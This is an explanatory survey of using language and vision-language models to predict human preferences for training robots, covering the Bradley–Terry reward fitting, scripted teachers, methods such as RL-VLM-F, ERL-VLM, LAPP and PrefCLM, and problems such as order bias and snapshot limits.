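# Using language models to predict human preferences over robot behaviour

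## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a human rater?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from comparisons between pieces of its own behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation and action, and the robot learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. This works when the function is easy to write, as it is for balancing a pole. Nobody knows quite how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a rough attempt often produces a robot that scores highly while doing something its designer did not want. But a person who watches two attempts can usually tell which went better. Preference-based methods collect many of these judgements and infer a reward function from them.

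Each judgement takes a person's time, so researchers have begun to get judgements from AI models instead. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and answers prompts in words, numbers or code. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images or video frames. Given a description of the task and a record of two attempts, either kind of model can pick the better one. Its answer, called a predicted preference, goes into the training data in place of a person's answer. Whether it is a suitable replacement depends on how the training uses it and on what counts as a correct answer.

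### The preference-learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Training starts with a random policy, the rule (in practice a neural network) by which the robot picks its next action. The training program cuts the robot's behaviour into short stretches, called trajectory segments, and shows them to a rater in pairs, as video clips one or two seconds long. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program stores choices and ties as preference labels and discards the pairs that the rater could not compare.

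A second network, the reward model, then learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the preferred clips get higher total scores. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these scores, just as it would on rewards specified by a programmer. As the policy's behaviour changes, the rater labels new clips, the reward model trains on those labels, and the process repeats.

A rater has to be available throughout training to label new behaviour, because a reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to what has already been labelled, and an improving policy keeps moving away from that. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, some runs on the video game Pong produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the rallies went on and on.

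Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and others had published versions of the basic idea by 2012, on small problems where researchers described the behaviour with hand-picked features. The 2017 paper made it work with deep networks. Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward function. A hopping robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to give.

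*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons with two changes. The robot first explores without a task, so that the early clips differ enough to be worth comparing, and the program rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes, so that it can reuse that experience. Experiments with AI raters now commonly build on PEBBLE. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) both did so and changed the source of the labels. RL-VLM-F has a VLM compare images, while PrefCLM has several LLMs assess numerical records of the motion.

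### From labels to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects scores to labels. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment A. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

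To fit the reward model, the program adjusts the network so as to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled pair is

loss = −[ y(A) log P(A over B) + y(B) log P(B over A) ]

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the rater chose A, y(A) is 0 and y(B) is 1 if the rater chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The logarithm is natural, and the total loss is the sum of the losses for all pairs.

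Suppose the scores of segment A sum to 2 and those of segment B to 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39, exp 1 is about 2.72, and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the label is for A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is for B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two sums equals, in size, the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.27 if the label is for A and 0.73 if it is for B. So if A was better, a mistaken label pushes the scores almost three times as hard as a correct one, and in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps the loss from any single label below about 3.

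A person's choice and a language model's choice enter the loss in the same form and with the same weight, so substituting one for the other is technically easy. For the same reason, the reward model learns any mistake the language model makes consistently. Random mistakes tend to cancel over many pairs, but the fitting procedure cannot distinguish a consistent bias from a preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the RL-VLM-F paper that such a bias can pass from the vision-language model into the reward and then into the policy.

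### What the comparisons cost

For their simulated benchmark tasks, Wang and colleagues allotted 600 comparisons to teaching a two-legged figure to walk, 1,200 to a four-legged one, 2,500 to pressing a button and 5,000 to opening a drawer. If each comparison takes ten seconds, one person would need about 14 hours to make the 5,000 comparisons for a single training run of the drawer task. The researchers did five runs of each task with different random starting points, and every run generates its own clips, so the drawer task would take about 70 hours in total.

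Ten seconds is an assumption, and measured times are both shorter and longer. The contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds for their very short clips. Longer recordings take longer to judge. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), twelve people each judged 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another, which took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds a pair. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people choosing signals for a robot spent 27 seconds on each query. At 26 seconds a pair, the drawer task would take 36 hours rather than 14.

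Raters lose attention well before that. Lyu and colleagues report that one participant called the work "incredibly tedious" after 36 pairs, and that another missed a small collision between the can and the table.

Paying people to label behaviour for one training run costs little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. It is harder to have someone available at every stage of every run, for each new task and each change to the algorithm. Nine years later, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, still name the cost of feedback as the constraint on scaling up the method.

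### Scripted teachers

Most researchers had stopped using human raters for routine experiments long before language models were good enough to replace them. They used a scripted teacher, a short program that totals the reward in each segment using a hand-written reward function and picks the segment with the higher total. The program labels each pair instantly, and researchers can use the same function to evaluate the finished policy.

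A teacher of this kind is also unrealistically perfect. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, therefore added teachers with human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip than the beginning. Others declare a tie when two clips have similar total rewards, or skip a pair when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.

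A scripted teacher needs a reward function, which preference learning was meant to do without. It can therefore test a learning algorithm on tasks that already have one, but it cannot teach a robot a task for which nobody has managed to write the reward. *B-Pref* gives social norms as an example of something hard to express in an engineered reward.

Even an existing reward function may leave out what people care about. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged walker could earn the maximum score while using only one leg. A scripted teacher built on that score would have rated this gait as highly as any other. With 200 comparisons from human trainers (the researchers themselves), the walker learned a natural gait on both legs.

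A language model is appealing as a rater because it works from a description of the task in words, which is much easier to write than a reward function. Its ratings may also reflect expectations that nobody thought to specify, such as that a two-legged robot should walk on both legs. Whether these are the right expectations has to be tested.

### Three standards for a predicted preference

Wang and colleagues used a spoon-feeding robot arm in a study with ten people. The arm had to carry small spheres, in place of food, to a seated person's mouth without spilling them. A model that compares two runs of this arm can be right or wrong in three separate senses.

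The simplest standard is the task's ground truth, such as whether food reached the mouth and whether any spilled. A simulator can compute this for any pair of runs, so it is easy to measure label accuracy, the share of predicted preferences that match the known answer, over thousands of pairs. But the known answer usually comes from a reward function or progress measure that somebody wrote, and it misses whatever that person left out. The one-legged walker, for example, had a perfect score by this standard.

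People judge more than whether a robot completes its task. Two runs may both deliver every sphere while one jerks to a stop just short of the teeth, and most people would presumably rate that one lower. Lyu and colleagues collected 636 successful runs of their can-moving arm and had 42 people compare pairs of them. Every pair would have tied on a test of task completion. In earlier interviews, all twelve participants had put either safety or efficiency first, and several also mentioned smooth motion or how the gripper grasped the can.

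Human agreement is the share of predicted preferences that match people's choices. It needs a comparison figure, because people do not fully agree with one another or even with themselves. One of the twelve first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault, then changed his mind when he saw that the robot could still pick it up. If two people agree on 80 per cent of pairs, a model that agrees with each of them on 78 per cent predicts their choices about as well as another person would.

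Another standard is what the particular person in the chair wants. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a user who asks the arm to move "slowly and cautiously" and one who finds its path to the mouth too direct and would prefer a curve. Another person might want to finish lunch quickly. Only the user's own choices or ratings can establish these preferences, so a poll of other people is no substitute.

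The same label can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose the spoon travels straight to the mouth in four seconds in run A, takes nine seconds and a gentle arc in run B, and spills nothing in either. The two runs are tied under the task's ground truth. Seven people in a panel of ten prefer B. The woman who eats with this arm every day is used to it, is hungry, and prefers A. A model that answers B therefore departs from the simulator's tie, matches most of the panel, and mispredicts her preference. A figure such as "85 per cent accurate" means little without knowing what the labels had to match, and a high score against a simulator's reward is weak evidence that a robot will suit the person it serves.

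### Reward code and direct control

Language models also help to train robots without predicting preferences. In one approach, used by the 2023 systems Eureka and Text2Reward, the model writes the reward function as code and the robot trains on it directly. Nobody compares segments, and there is no reward model to fit. Wang and colleagues note in the RL-VLM-F paper that such methods usually need access to the simulator's code and exact measurements of every object, which are hard to get for something like a crumpled cloth. PrefCLM is a borderline case because its LLMs also write code, but that code scores whole segments and its output becomes a preference label.

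A model can also control the robot directly. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce the robot's movements, so the model is itself the policy. These models can also learn from preferences. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) proposes training such a model on ranked trajectories, and notes that some newer methods learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model. In the preference-learning loop, by contrast, the language model is used only during training. The finished policy runs without it, so the language model can be far too large and slow to steer an arm in real time.

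## How does a model judge robot behaviour from images?

In RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024), a vision-language model compares images, an approach that much of the later work followed. The user writes one phrase for each task, such as "to open the drawer" or "to straighten the blue rope", and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

### From two images to a label

While the robot acts, the program saves a camera image of every step. At regular intervals, it draws random pairs of images from those saved so far and asks the VLM about each pair. In the tabletop tasks, it did this for 40 pairs after every 4,000 steps, up to a total of 20,000.

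The VLM answers in two stages. The program first gives it both images and asks it to describe each one and say whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The VLM replies in free text. The program then pastes that reply into a second prompt, which contains no images, and asks for a single number. The number is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and -1 if the reply expresses uncertainty or describes no difference.

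When Wang and colleagues merged the two stages into one prompt, the robots did worse on three of the four tasks tested. Keeping the stages separate probably helps because the model can base its label on specific details in the written description, but it requires a second query for every pair.

The program drops each pair that received a -1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each segment is a single image, so each sum in the formula has one term, and the reward model learns to score individual images. The program then rescores past experience and continues training, as in PEBBLE.

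### Seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tried the method on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. One was balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three came from MetaWorld, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for a robot arm: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three were folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Gemini-Pro labelled the pairs for every task except cloth folding, where it performed poorly, so the researchers used GPT-4V instead. A usage quota limited GPT-4V to 500 labels.

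The most informative comparison was with a scripted teacher that labelled pairs using the simulator's reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or beat this teacher on six of the seven tasks and did worse only on the cloth task. It also beat rewards computed with CLIP, an older kind of model that measures how closely an image matches a phrase. The CLIP rewards were good enough only for the pole task.

The set-up made the images easier for the VLM to judge than they would be in a real kitchen. In the MetaWorld tasks, the researchers made the robot arm transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object, and they moved the camera to put the object near the centre of the picture. They also started the gripper close to the object, which was important because the images could not show whether the transparent arm was getting nearer. The reward came from images, but the policy received exact positions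 from the simulator.

On the cube-sweeping task, Sweep Into, the VLM's labels produced a better policy than the scripted teacher's. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the simulator's reward function, which gives credit for grasping the cube. A robot can push a cube into a hole without grasping it, so the scripted teacher sometimes preferred behaviour that did not help. The VLM's only description of the task was the goal "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole".

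This account is plausible but untested. Some of the success is also due to the phrase, which names the same quantity the researchers used to measure progress on this task, the distance between the cube and the hole. The phrase was much quicker to write than reward code, but choosing it still involved a small amount of reward design.

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Luu, Lee and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F from its published code with a newer model, Gemini-1.5-Pro. They got success rates similar to the original results for the drawer and the cube, but a lower one for the football.

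### Where the mistakes fall

Wang and colleagues compared the VLM's labels with the simulator's reward to see which pairs it got wrong. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by how far the two images differed in task progress. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, while wrong labels and answers of -1 became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and football tasks. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones in every task.

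*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five newer models. The models' average accuracy rose from 61.5 per cent for frames up to five steps apart to 99.7 per cent for frames more than 30 steps apart, though only two of the four tasks had frames that far apart.

A VLM's mistakes are fairly harmless when the two images are nearly the same, such as a drawer open by ten centimetres and one open by eleven, because the wrong label misleads the robot very little. But these mistakes leave the reward model with poor information about fine differences. In recordings of an expert doing each MetaWorld task, the reward learned by RL-VLM-F broadly rose with progress but dipped many times. On Sweep Into, the reward was not highest where progress was greatest.

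How often a VLM abstains depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Müller and Kudenko tested two small models in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Ovis2 answered -1, meaning that it could not tell, in less than 1 per cent of cases on four MetaWorld tasks. Its accuracy there was between 48 and 59 per cent, so a VLM that rarely abstains may just be guessing. Qwen3-VL abstained in 6 or 7 per cent of cases on three kitchen tasks, where it was right 60 to 75 per cent of the time. With a prompt that urged caution, the five models in the study by Wu and colleagues abstained on 76 per cent of the closest pairs.

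### Comparisons, scores and ratings

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the VLM rated one image at a time, with the same number of queries. It gave each image a score from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the robot had achieved the goal, and the reward model learned to reproduce the scores. The resulting policies did worse than those of RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks.

The drawer task shows how scoring can fail. Early in training the robot almost never opens the drawer, and the reward model trained on scores predicted 0 at every step. Wang and colleagues think this happened because most of the VLM's scores were 0. The robot can't learn from a reward that never changes. Comparing two failures can still provide a useful signal, since one drawer may be slightly more open than the other. With comparisons, the VLM also doesn't have to apply the same scale to thousands of images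 across separate queries.

Luu and colleagues went back to judging one segment at a time, but with words instead of decimals. Their system, ERL-VLM, asks the VLM to rate a segment as, for example, "bad", "average" or "good". They argue that each comparison conveys little information, takes about twice as much input as a rating, and is wasted if the answer is -1.

Turning ratings into a reward takes a different formula. Let R be the reward model's total for a segment, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the current training batch. Boundaries b(0) = 0, b(1), and so on up to b(n) = 1 divide this range into n classes. The predicted probability that the VLM will put the segment in class i is

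P(class i) = exp[ −(R − b(i)) (R − b(i+1)) ] / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

The product of the two brackets is negative only if R lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. With three classes of equal width and R = 0.5, the middle class gets 0.36 and the other two get 0.32 each. The program places the boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the VLM assigned to it.

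ERL-VLM had the same problem as the 0-to-1 scores. Early ratings were nearly all "bad", so many training batches contained no other class and the reward model learned to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues fixed this by drawing every batch from all the classes and giving the rare ones more weight. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which limits the effect of any one mistaken rating. This second change helped most. Four classes gave worse results than two or three on both tasks where Luu and colleagues varied the number. Two classes worked best for the cube, which is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be partly open.

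With these changes, ERL-VLM beat RL-VLM-F and the other VLM-based methods on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks, over three runs each. The largest gains came in ALFRED, a simulated household where a robot follows instructions such as "Pick up the tomato from the sink". But ALFRED's 20 tasks shared 1,500 queries, or 75 per task, which is very few for a method that learns from comparisons. On the drawer task, where ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F both had 10,000 queries, they did about equally well.

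*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested several VLMs on robot videos and on candidate answers to questions about those videos. Each model both scored the examples from 1 to 5 and compared them directly. On 1,000 examples that people had also judged, every model's comparisons matched the human ratings more closely than its scores did. For the researchers' own model, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order.

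A model's scores often contradict its comparisons. GPT-5-mini supplied the training labels for *TrustRoboReward*, and in about 20 per cent of the pairs it preferred the item it had scored lower. *TrustRoboReward* keeps the comparison and changes the scores as little as possible to fit. If A beats B but A scored 2 and B scored 3, both move to 2.5 and then round to 3. Apart from the rounding, this makes the scores more accurate if the comparisons are right, but any bias the comparisons share carries over to the scores.

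A model that does well at one format may not do well at the other. RoboReward, an earlier model trained only to score videos, gave the most accurate progress scores of any model in the tests for *TrustRoboReward*. But its larger version picked the right answer in only 61 per cent of video comparisons, against 83 per cent for a model of the same size trained to both score and compare videos.

A single comparison thus seems more reliable than a single coarse rating, but coarse ratings are more useful when queries are limited. These results provide little evidence about systems with plenty of queries and a stronger VLM.

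### What a snapshot leaves out

A single image does not show a robot's speed, smoothness or force, or anything that happened earlier and left no trace. A closed drawer looks the same whether the robot eased it shut or slammed it, and a table may be clean because nothing spilled or because the robot has just wiped it. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the quality of the task is visible in one image or a sequence of images. Their experiments used one image each time.

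Their tasks suit this restriction, because a drawer's position or a rope's straightness is easy to see. But a reward based only on such outcomes does not reflect how the robot achieved them. The arm is invisible in the MetaWorld images, so the VLM could not have judged whether it moved clumsily.

A still image from a fixed camera also loses depth. Müller and Kudenko point out that a VLM may be unable to match the simulator's answer for this reason alone. They add that some pairs of images have no obvious answer. For example, the robot may have a firm grip on the handle in one image, while in the other it has lost its grip but the door is further open.

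One remedy is to draw the motion, as *VARP* (2025) does by giving the VLM a two-dimensional sketch of the robot's path along with the final image of the attempt. It otherwise keeps the two-stage prompt. A sketch can show a detour or a wobble, but not how hard the gripper squeezed.

Another option is to show several frames. For the household tasks, ERL-VLM gives the VLM a series of images along with the names of the actions between them, such as "MoveAhead" or "Pickup". The prompt asks the VLM to say what changed from each frame to the next and then rate each change. A change that brings the target object into view can count as "average" even if the task is unfinished. A rating based only on the final image could not credit that change. The VLM needed some help to interpret the frames, so the prompt explains that an object the robot has picked up appears near the bottom of the picture.

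Luu and colleagues used single images again when they tested the method on a physical arm. They recorded 50 human-guided demonstrations of each task, had Gemini rate them, and trained a policy on the recordings. The policy opened a drawer in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 37 per cent for a policy that received a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23 per cent for one that simply imitated the demonstrations.

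Systems such as TrustRoboReward work from whole videos. A video shows speed and smoothness, but the VLM will use them only if it can perceive the differences and is prompted to consider them. *TrustRoboReward* prompts the model to judge only the final state and ignore time limits, so a slow or jerky success should score as well as a fast, smooth one.

Models can also misread simple events on video. In one example from the same study, a robot was told to put an onion in a big pot. It left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but both versions of RoboReward and two general-purpose models gave it a 4 or 5.

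Force is hard to judge even from good video, since a gripper pressing hard on a handle may look the same as one pressing lightly. Wu and colleagues trained a physical robot from a VLM's preferences and found that it sometimes pushed much too hard. They addressed this without the VLM, by confining the arm to a safe area and writing a penalty by hand for movements that an obstacle had blocked.

### The order of the images

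A VLM's judgement often depends on which image comes first. Müller and Kudenko tested this by asking about every possible pair of 100 images in both orders, for a total of 10,000 questions per task. A model without an order bias would choose the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose it 81 to 94 per cent of the time on the four MetaWorld tasks. Qwen3-VL was much closer to half on the kitchen tasks, though the tasks and the prompt differed as well as the model.

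In the published counts for the window-opening task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times. Each pair was shown in both orders, so preferring the same image both times means choosing the first position once and the second position once. Ovis2 can therefore have been consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images, or 13 per cent. On the rest, it chose the same position both times, regardless of which image was there.

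Researchers who study images outside robotics report similar trouble:

| Study | What the model judged | Measured effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* (2026) | Pairs of graphic designs, six VLMs | Position decided 44 to 87 per cent of verdicts |
| *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) | Questions about several images, GPT-4o | Answers differed in about 25 per cent of cases between the best and worst orders |
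| *EditReward* (2025) | Pairs of edited images, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55 per cent accuracy with the better image on the left, 50 per cent with it on the right |

These figures measure different things. The five-point gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which looks small beside the others, is a difference in accuracy rather than a count of changed answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also uses a difference in accuracy, between a benchmark's original order and the reverse. That measure can miss the bias altogether. If the better image comes first in half of the pairs, a model that always picks the first image scores 50 per cent in both orders, so the difference is zero.

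Order bias harms a reward model less than a bias about content would. RL-VLM-F draws its pairs at random, so the better image is equally likely to come first or second. If a VLM always answers "second", its labels are right half the time, and they cancel out over many similar pairs. Müller and Kudenko note that such labels push the learned scores towards zero. The robot's reward signal is then weak but not misleading, and most of the queries are wasted. Order bias would do more harm if a program always put the newer behaviour second, because the reward model would learn that newer behaviour is better.

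The usual remedy for order effects is to ask twice with the order swapped and keep only the pairs on which the answers agree. *Visual Persuasion* (2026), which studies how VLMs choose between pictures of products and hotels, does this. The method doubles the number of queries and can discard much of the data. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among four images made the same choice in every order tried for only 46 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, its advantage over random choice was 0.123 on the study's scale, compared with 0.047 over all prompts.

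Wu and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They started with the prompt from RL-VLM-F, but found that the VLM favoured the later candidate and attributed details of one image to the other. In their version, the VLM describes each candidate separately before comparing them. They report that this largely removed both faults.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. When it contradicts itself on a pair after the order is swapped, one of its two answers is right and the other is wrong, so only the consistent pairs can move its overall accuracy away from 50 per cent. On the window task, Ovis2's overall accuracy of 54.7 per cent implies that it was right on at least nine in ten of its consistent pairs. On the drawer and door tasks, its overall accuracy was below chance, so its consistent answers were wrong more often than right. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer and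 the oddly shaped door handle may have looked unlike anything in the model's training data. Keeping only the consistent answers on those two tasks would have removed the guesses but left a set of mostly wrong labels.

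## How does a model judge robot behaviour from text and numbers?

At every time step, a simulator records numbers that show how fast a robot is moving and which of its feet carry weight. A still image shows little of either. A language model can use these records without a picture by reading the raw numbers, reading a description of them in words, or writing a program that scores them.

Suppose a robot arm is opening a drawer. The raw record is a table with a row for each time step and columns for the position of the gripper, the position of the handle and the command to each joint. A verbal description of the same attempt might be "the gripper took hold of the handle, slipped off, and left the drawer a third open". A model can write a scoring program without seeing either the table or the description. It gets the task and a list of the variables in the record, and it returns code that turns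 any record into a score. When two segments are compared, the one with the higher score wins.

Descriptions in words suit a model trained on text, but someone has to write the software that produces them and define in advance what counts as taking hold or slipping off. This approach is easiest where the text already exists, as in Motif, a 2023 system in which an LLM compared the short messages that the video game NetHack displays. Robots rarely produce such messages, and three robot systems from 2024 and 2025 used numbers or code instead.

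Language models can have trouble with numbers, even with simple counting. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) gives an example from Darkroom, a toy task in which an agent moves around a grid towards a goal square. Each record is a list of the squares visited, so judging which of two records is better mostly means counting how often the goal appears in each. Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly from the same prompt, and its published sample answer includes a short Python program. GPT-4.1 can run code, but it also differs from the Qwen models in other ways, so the test doesn't show how much the program helped.

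### LAPP: labels from raw numbers

In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini label raw numerical records while simulated robots trained. They chose numbers over video because they considered models such as GPT-4o too slow, too expensive and too weak on fine detail in video. Most of the tasks used the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot.

The prompt describes the task and the desired style of movement, explains each variable, suggests some criteria and sets the answer format. For walking on flat ground, the record of each segment contains the robot's commands, its velocity and rate of rotation, the height and tilt of its body, and whether each foot is touching the ground. The LLM answers 0 or 1 to pick the better segment in a pair, 2 if they are equally good and 3 if it cannot compare them. The prompt encourages it to use 2 and 3 sparingly. Each query contains five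 pairs, which saves repeating the instructions.

The LLM also has to adapt its criteria to the robot's progress. While every attempt ends in a fall, standing up is better than lying down. Once the robot walks reliably, the choice can depend on its rhythm or on how well it follows commands. Jian and colleagues left the LLM to decide what mattered at each point instead of programming these stages.

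The reward model is a small transformer, the type of network that LLMs also use. For walking on flat ground, it scores one moment at a time, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies as usual. Stepping rate can't be determined from a single reading of the feet, so for that task and for backflips the network reads up to eight consecutive time steps before giving a score.

To allow for mistakes, Jian and colleagues assume that the LLM answers at random 15 per cent of the time. They replace the predicted probability P with

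P′(A over B) = 0.85 × P(A over B) + 0.075

Christiano and colleagues made the same correction for human raters, using 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, the correction keeps the loss from any single label below about 2.6. The 15 per cent is an assumption about the LLM, not a measured error rate.

The program trains nine of these networks on 90 per cent of the labels, tests them on the rest, and averages the three with the lowest loss. The robot then trains on

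reward = environment reward + β × predicted preference score

where β is 1 for every task except the backflip. There it is 50, because some terms in the backflip's environment reward are very large. At regular intervals the LLM labels new behaviour and the program refits the networks to recent labels only.

The environment reward is a conventional hand-written function, which in most tasks comes from earlier work by specialists. LAPP therefore adds preferences to an existing reward, whereas RL-VLM-F learns the whole reward from labels.

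### Gaits, hands and backflips

Jian and colleagues compared LAPP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the environment reward alone. They also compared it with Eureka, in which GPT-4o wrote 80 reward functions for each task and the program kept the best.

| Simulated task | Measure | PPO | Eureka | LAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring from a kettle with two hands | Success | 92% | about 93% | 99% |
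| Passing a ball from hand to hand | Success | 91% | about 92% | 97% |
| Turning a cup with two hands | Success | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Walking with quick steps | Steps per second | 2.78 | 3.06 | 4.54 |
| Walking with slow steps | Steps per second | 2.78 | 2.38 | 1.67 |
| Backflip | Rotation | 49° | 53° | 360° |

The improvements on the hand tasks are modest because the hand-written rewards already worked well. LAPP learned faster than both alternatives on flat ground, stairs and scattered obstacles. It had no advantage on slopes and wavy ground, where every method learned quickly.

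For the walking tasks, Eureka is the fairer comparison, since nothing in PPO's reward mentioned the stepping rate. Eureka's LLM received the same request as LAPP's and had less effect on the robot. Jian and colleagues also asked for a bounding gait, in which the two front feet land together and then the two rear feet. LAPP's robot synchronised both pairs, while Eureka's synchronised only the rear one. They measured the error by averaging

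|FL − FR| + |RL − RR|

over time, where each term is 1 if that foot (front left, front right, rear left or rear right) is on the ground and 0 if it is in the air.

This formula uses only the foot contacts, so a programmer could have added it to the reward directly. The experiment did not include a baseline with such a hand-written reward, so it shows that LAPP controlled the gait better than reward code from GPT-4o did, but not that the gait was too hard to specify by hand.

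The backflip needed a lot of preparation. The robot first learned to jump straight up. During training, it started from random positions in the air and weighed less than the real machine, but it had its full weight in the test. PPO and Eureka had the same help but could not turn the robot halfway over.

How the reward model was trained mattered as much as its labels. The robot rotated only 57 degrees when Jian and colleagues used a simpler network that scored single moments, and only 40 degrees when they drew labels from all of training instead of the latest part. Old labels are a particular problem in LAPP because the LLM may have made them using a standard that no longer applies.

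On the kettle task, both of these variants improved at first, then fell to a 20 per cent success rate. With the environment reward alone, the robot had reached 92 per cent, so a poor preference score can make a robot fail at a task it would otherwise have learned.

Policies trained in simulation also worked on a physical Go2, which trotted, bounded and climbed stairs 17 centimetres high. PPO and Eureka policies with the same amount of training often stumbled on the stairs. But the researchers took the stair-climbing policies from epoch 2,200 of a run that normally lasts 5,000, so this test is better evidence of how quickly each method learns than of how well the robot eventually climbs.

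### RL-SaLLM-F: comparing with an imagined attempt

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) introduced RL-SaLLM-F, which replaces the scripted teacher with an LLM. The LLM reads the task and the coordinates of two segments as text and picks the better segment, without access to the simulator's reward.

The method addresses what the paper calls query ambiguity. Early in training, when the robot most needs guidance, an arm that should press a button mostly waves about in empty space. When the LLM compares two segments of this movement, neither is meaningfully better, so its choice is close to a guess and the reward model learns little from it.

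RL-SaLLM-F therefore asks the LLM to write an improved attempt as a new list of coordinates. If both real segments leave the gripper 30 centimetres from the button, the imagined one can bring it to the button. The program treats the imagined attempt as the better one in a further comparison, which gives the reward model a clear example of progress before the robot has made any.

No robot has carried out the imagined attempt, and it may be impossible, since the coordinates could pass through a table or require a sudden jump. The attempt can still be useful, because the reward model only has to learn that positions nearer the button are better, and the robot finds its own way there by trial and error. A subtler risk is that imagined paths differ from real ones in irrelevant ways, such as being straighter or more evenly spaced. Since the imagined path is always labelled as the better one, the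 reward model could learn to reward those features too.

The program checks its labels with the usual remedy for order effects, asking about each pair of real segments in both orders and discarding the pair if the answers conflict.

The paper concludes from experiments on MetaWorld tasks that the LLM's feedback can replace a scripted teacher's. Label accuracy on real pairs would only partly show how well this method works, because the reward model also learns from the imagined attempts.

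RL-SaLLM-F does not use the simulator's reward, but its LLM still needs the exact positions of the gripper and the object. A simulator already has these positions, whereas a robot in a house would need some way to track them.

### PrefCLM: code as a judge

PrefCLM has an LLM write scoring functions before the comparisons start. It queries GPT-4o ten times for each task, and each copy of the model, which the paper calls an agent, writes its own function. The ten functions are then used to judge all the pairs in the training run.

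The prompt contains a one-sentence description of the task and a Python outline of the simulator that lists the available variables. The LLM must write a function that takes a whole segment and returns one number, assessing both the individual steps and patterns across the segment. If the code crashes, the program sends the LLM the error message and a request for a corrected version.

For the walking task, the simulator's own reward covers the robot's speed, the height of its torso and how upright it is. The four sample functions in the PrefCLM paper include all of these, but also penalise large joint commands, which waste energy, and reward steadiness or smooth motion. A simulated cheetah ran on two legs after training with PrefCLM but hopped on its back leg after training with a scripted teacher, though the hopping version earned more reward. Wang and colleagues think extra criteria like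 these explain the difference in gait.

Code has the advantage that anyone can read it and check it for flaws, such as those in the published samples for pressing a button. One function rewards the gripper for being close to the button, lined up with it and moving smoothly, but gives no credit for pressing it. Another gives 30 per cent of its score for completing the task, but only if the gripper and the button have exactly the same coordinates. Measured positions almost never match to the last decimal place, so the robot would hardly ever earn that part of the score.

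A third function is meant to reward a steady hand. It pools the hand's width, depth and height coordinates into one list before calculating their spread, so the result depends largely on where the hand is and much less on how steadily it moves. The code runs without an error, so the automatic repair step would not catch any of these faults.
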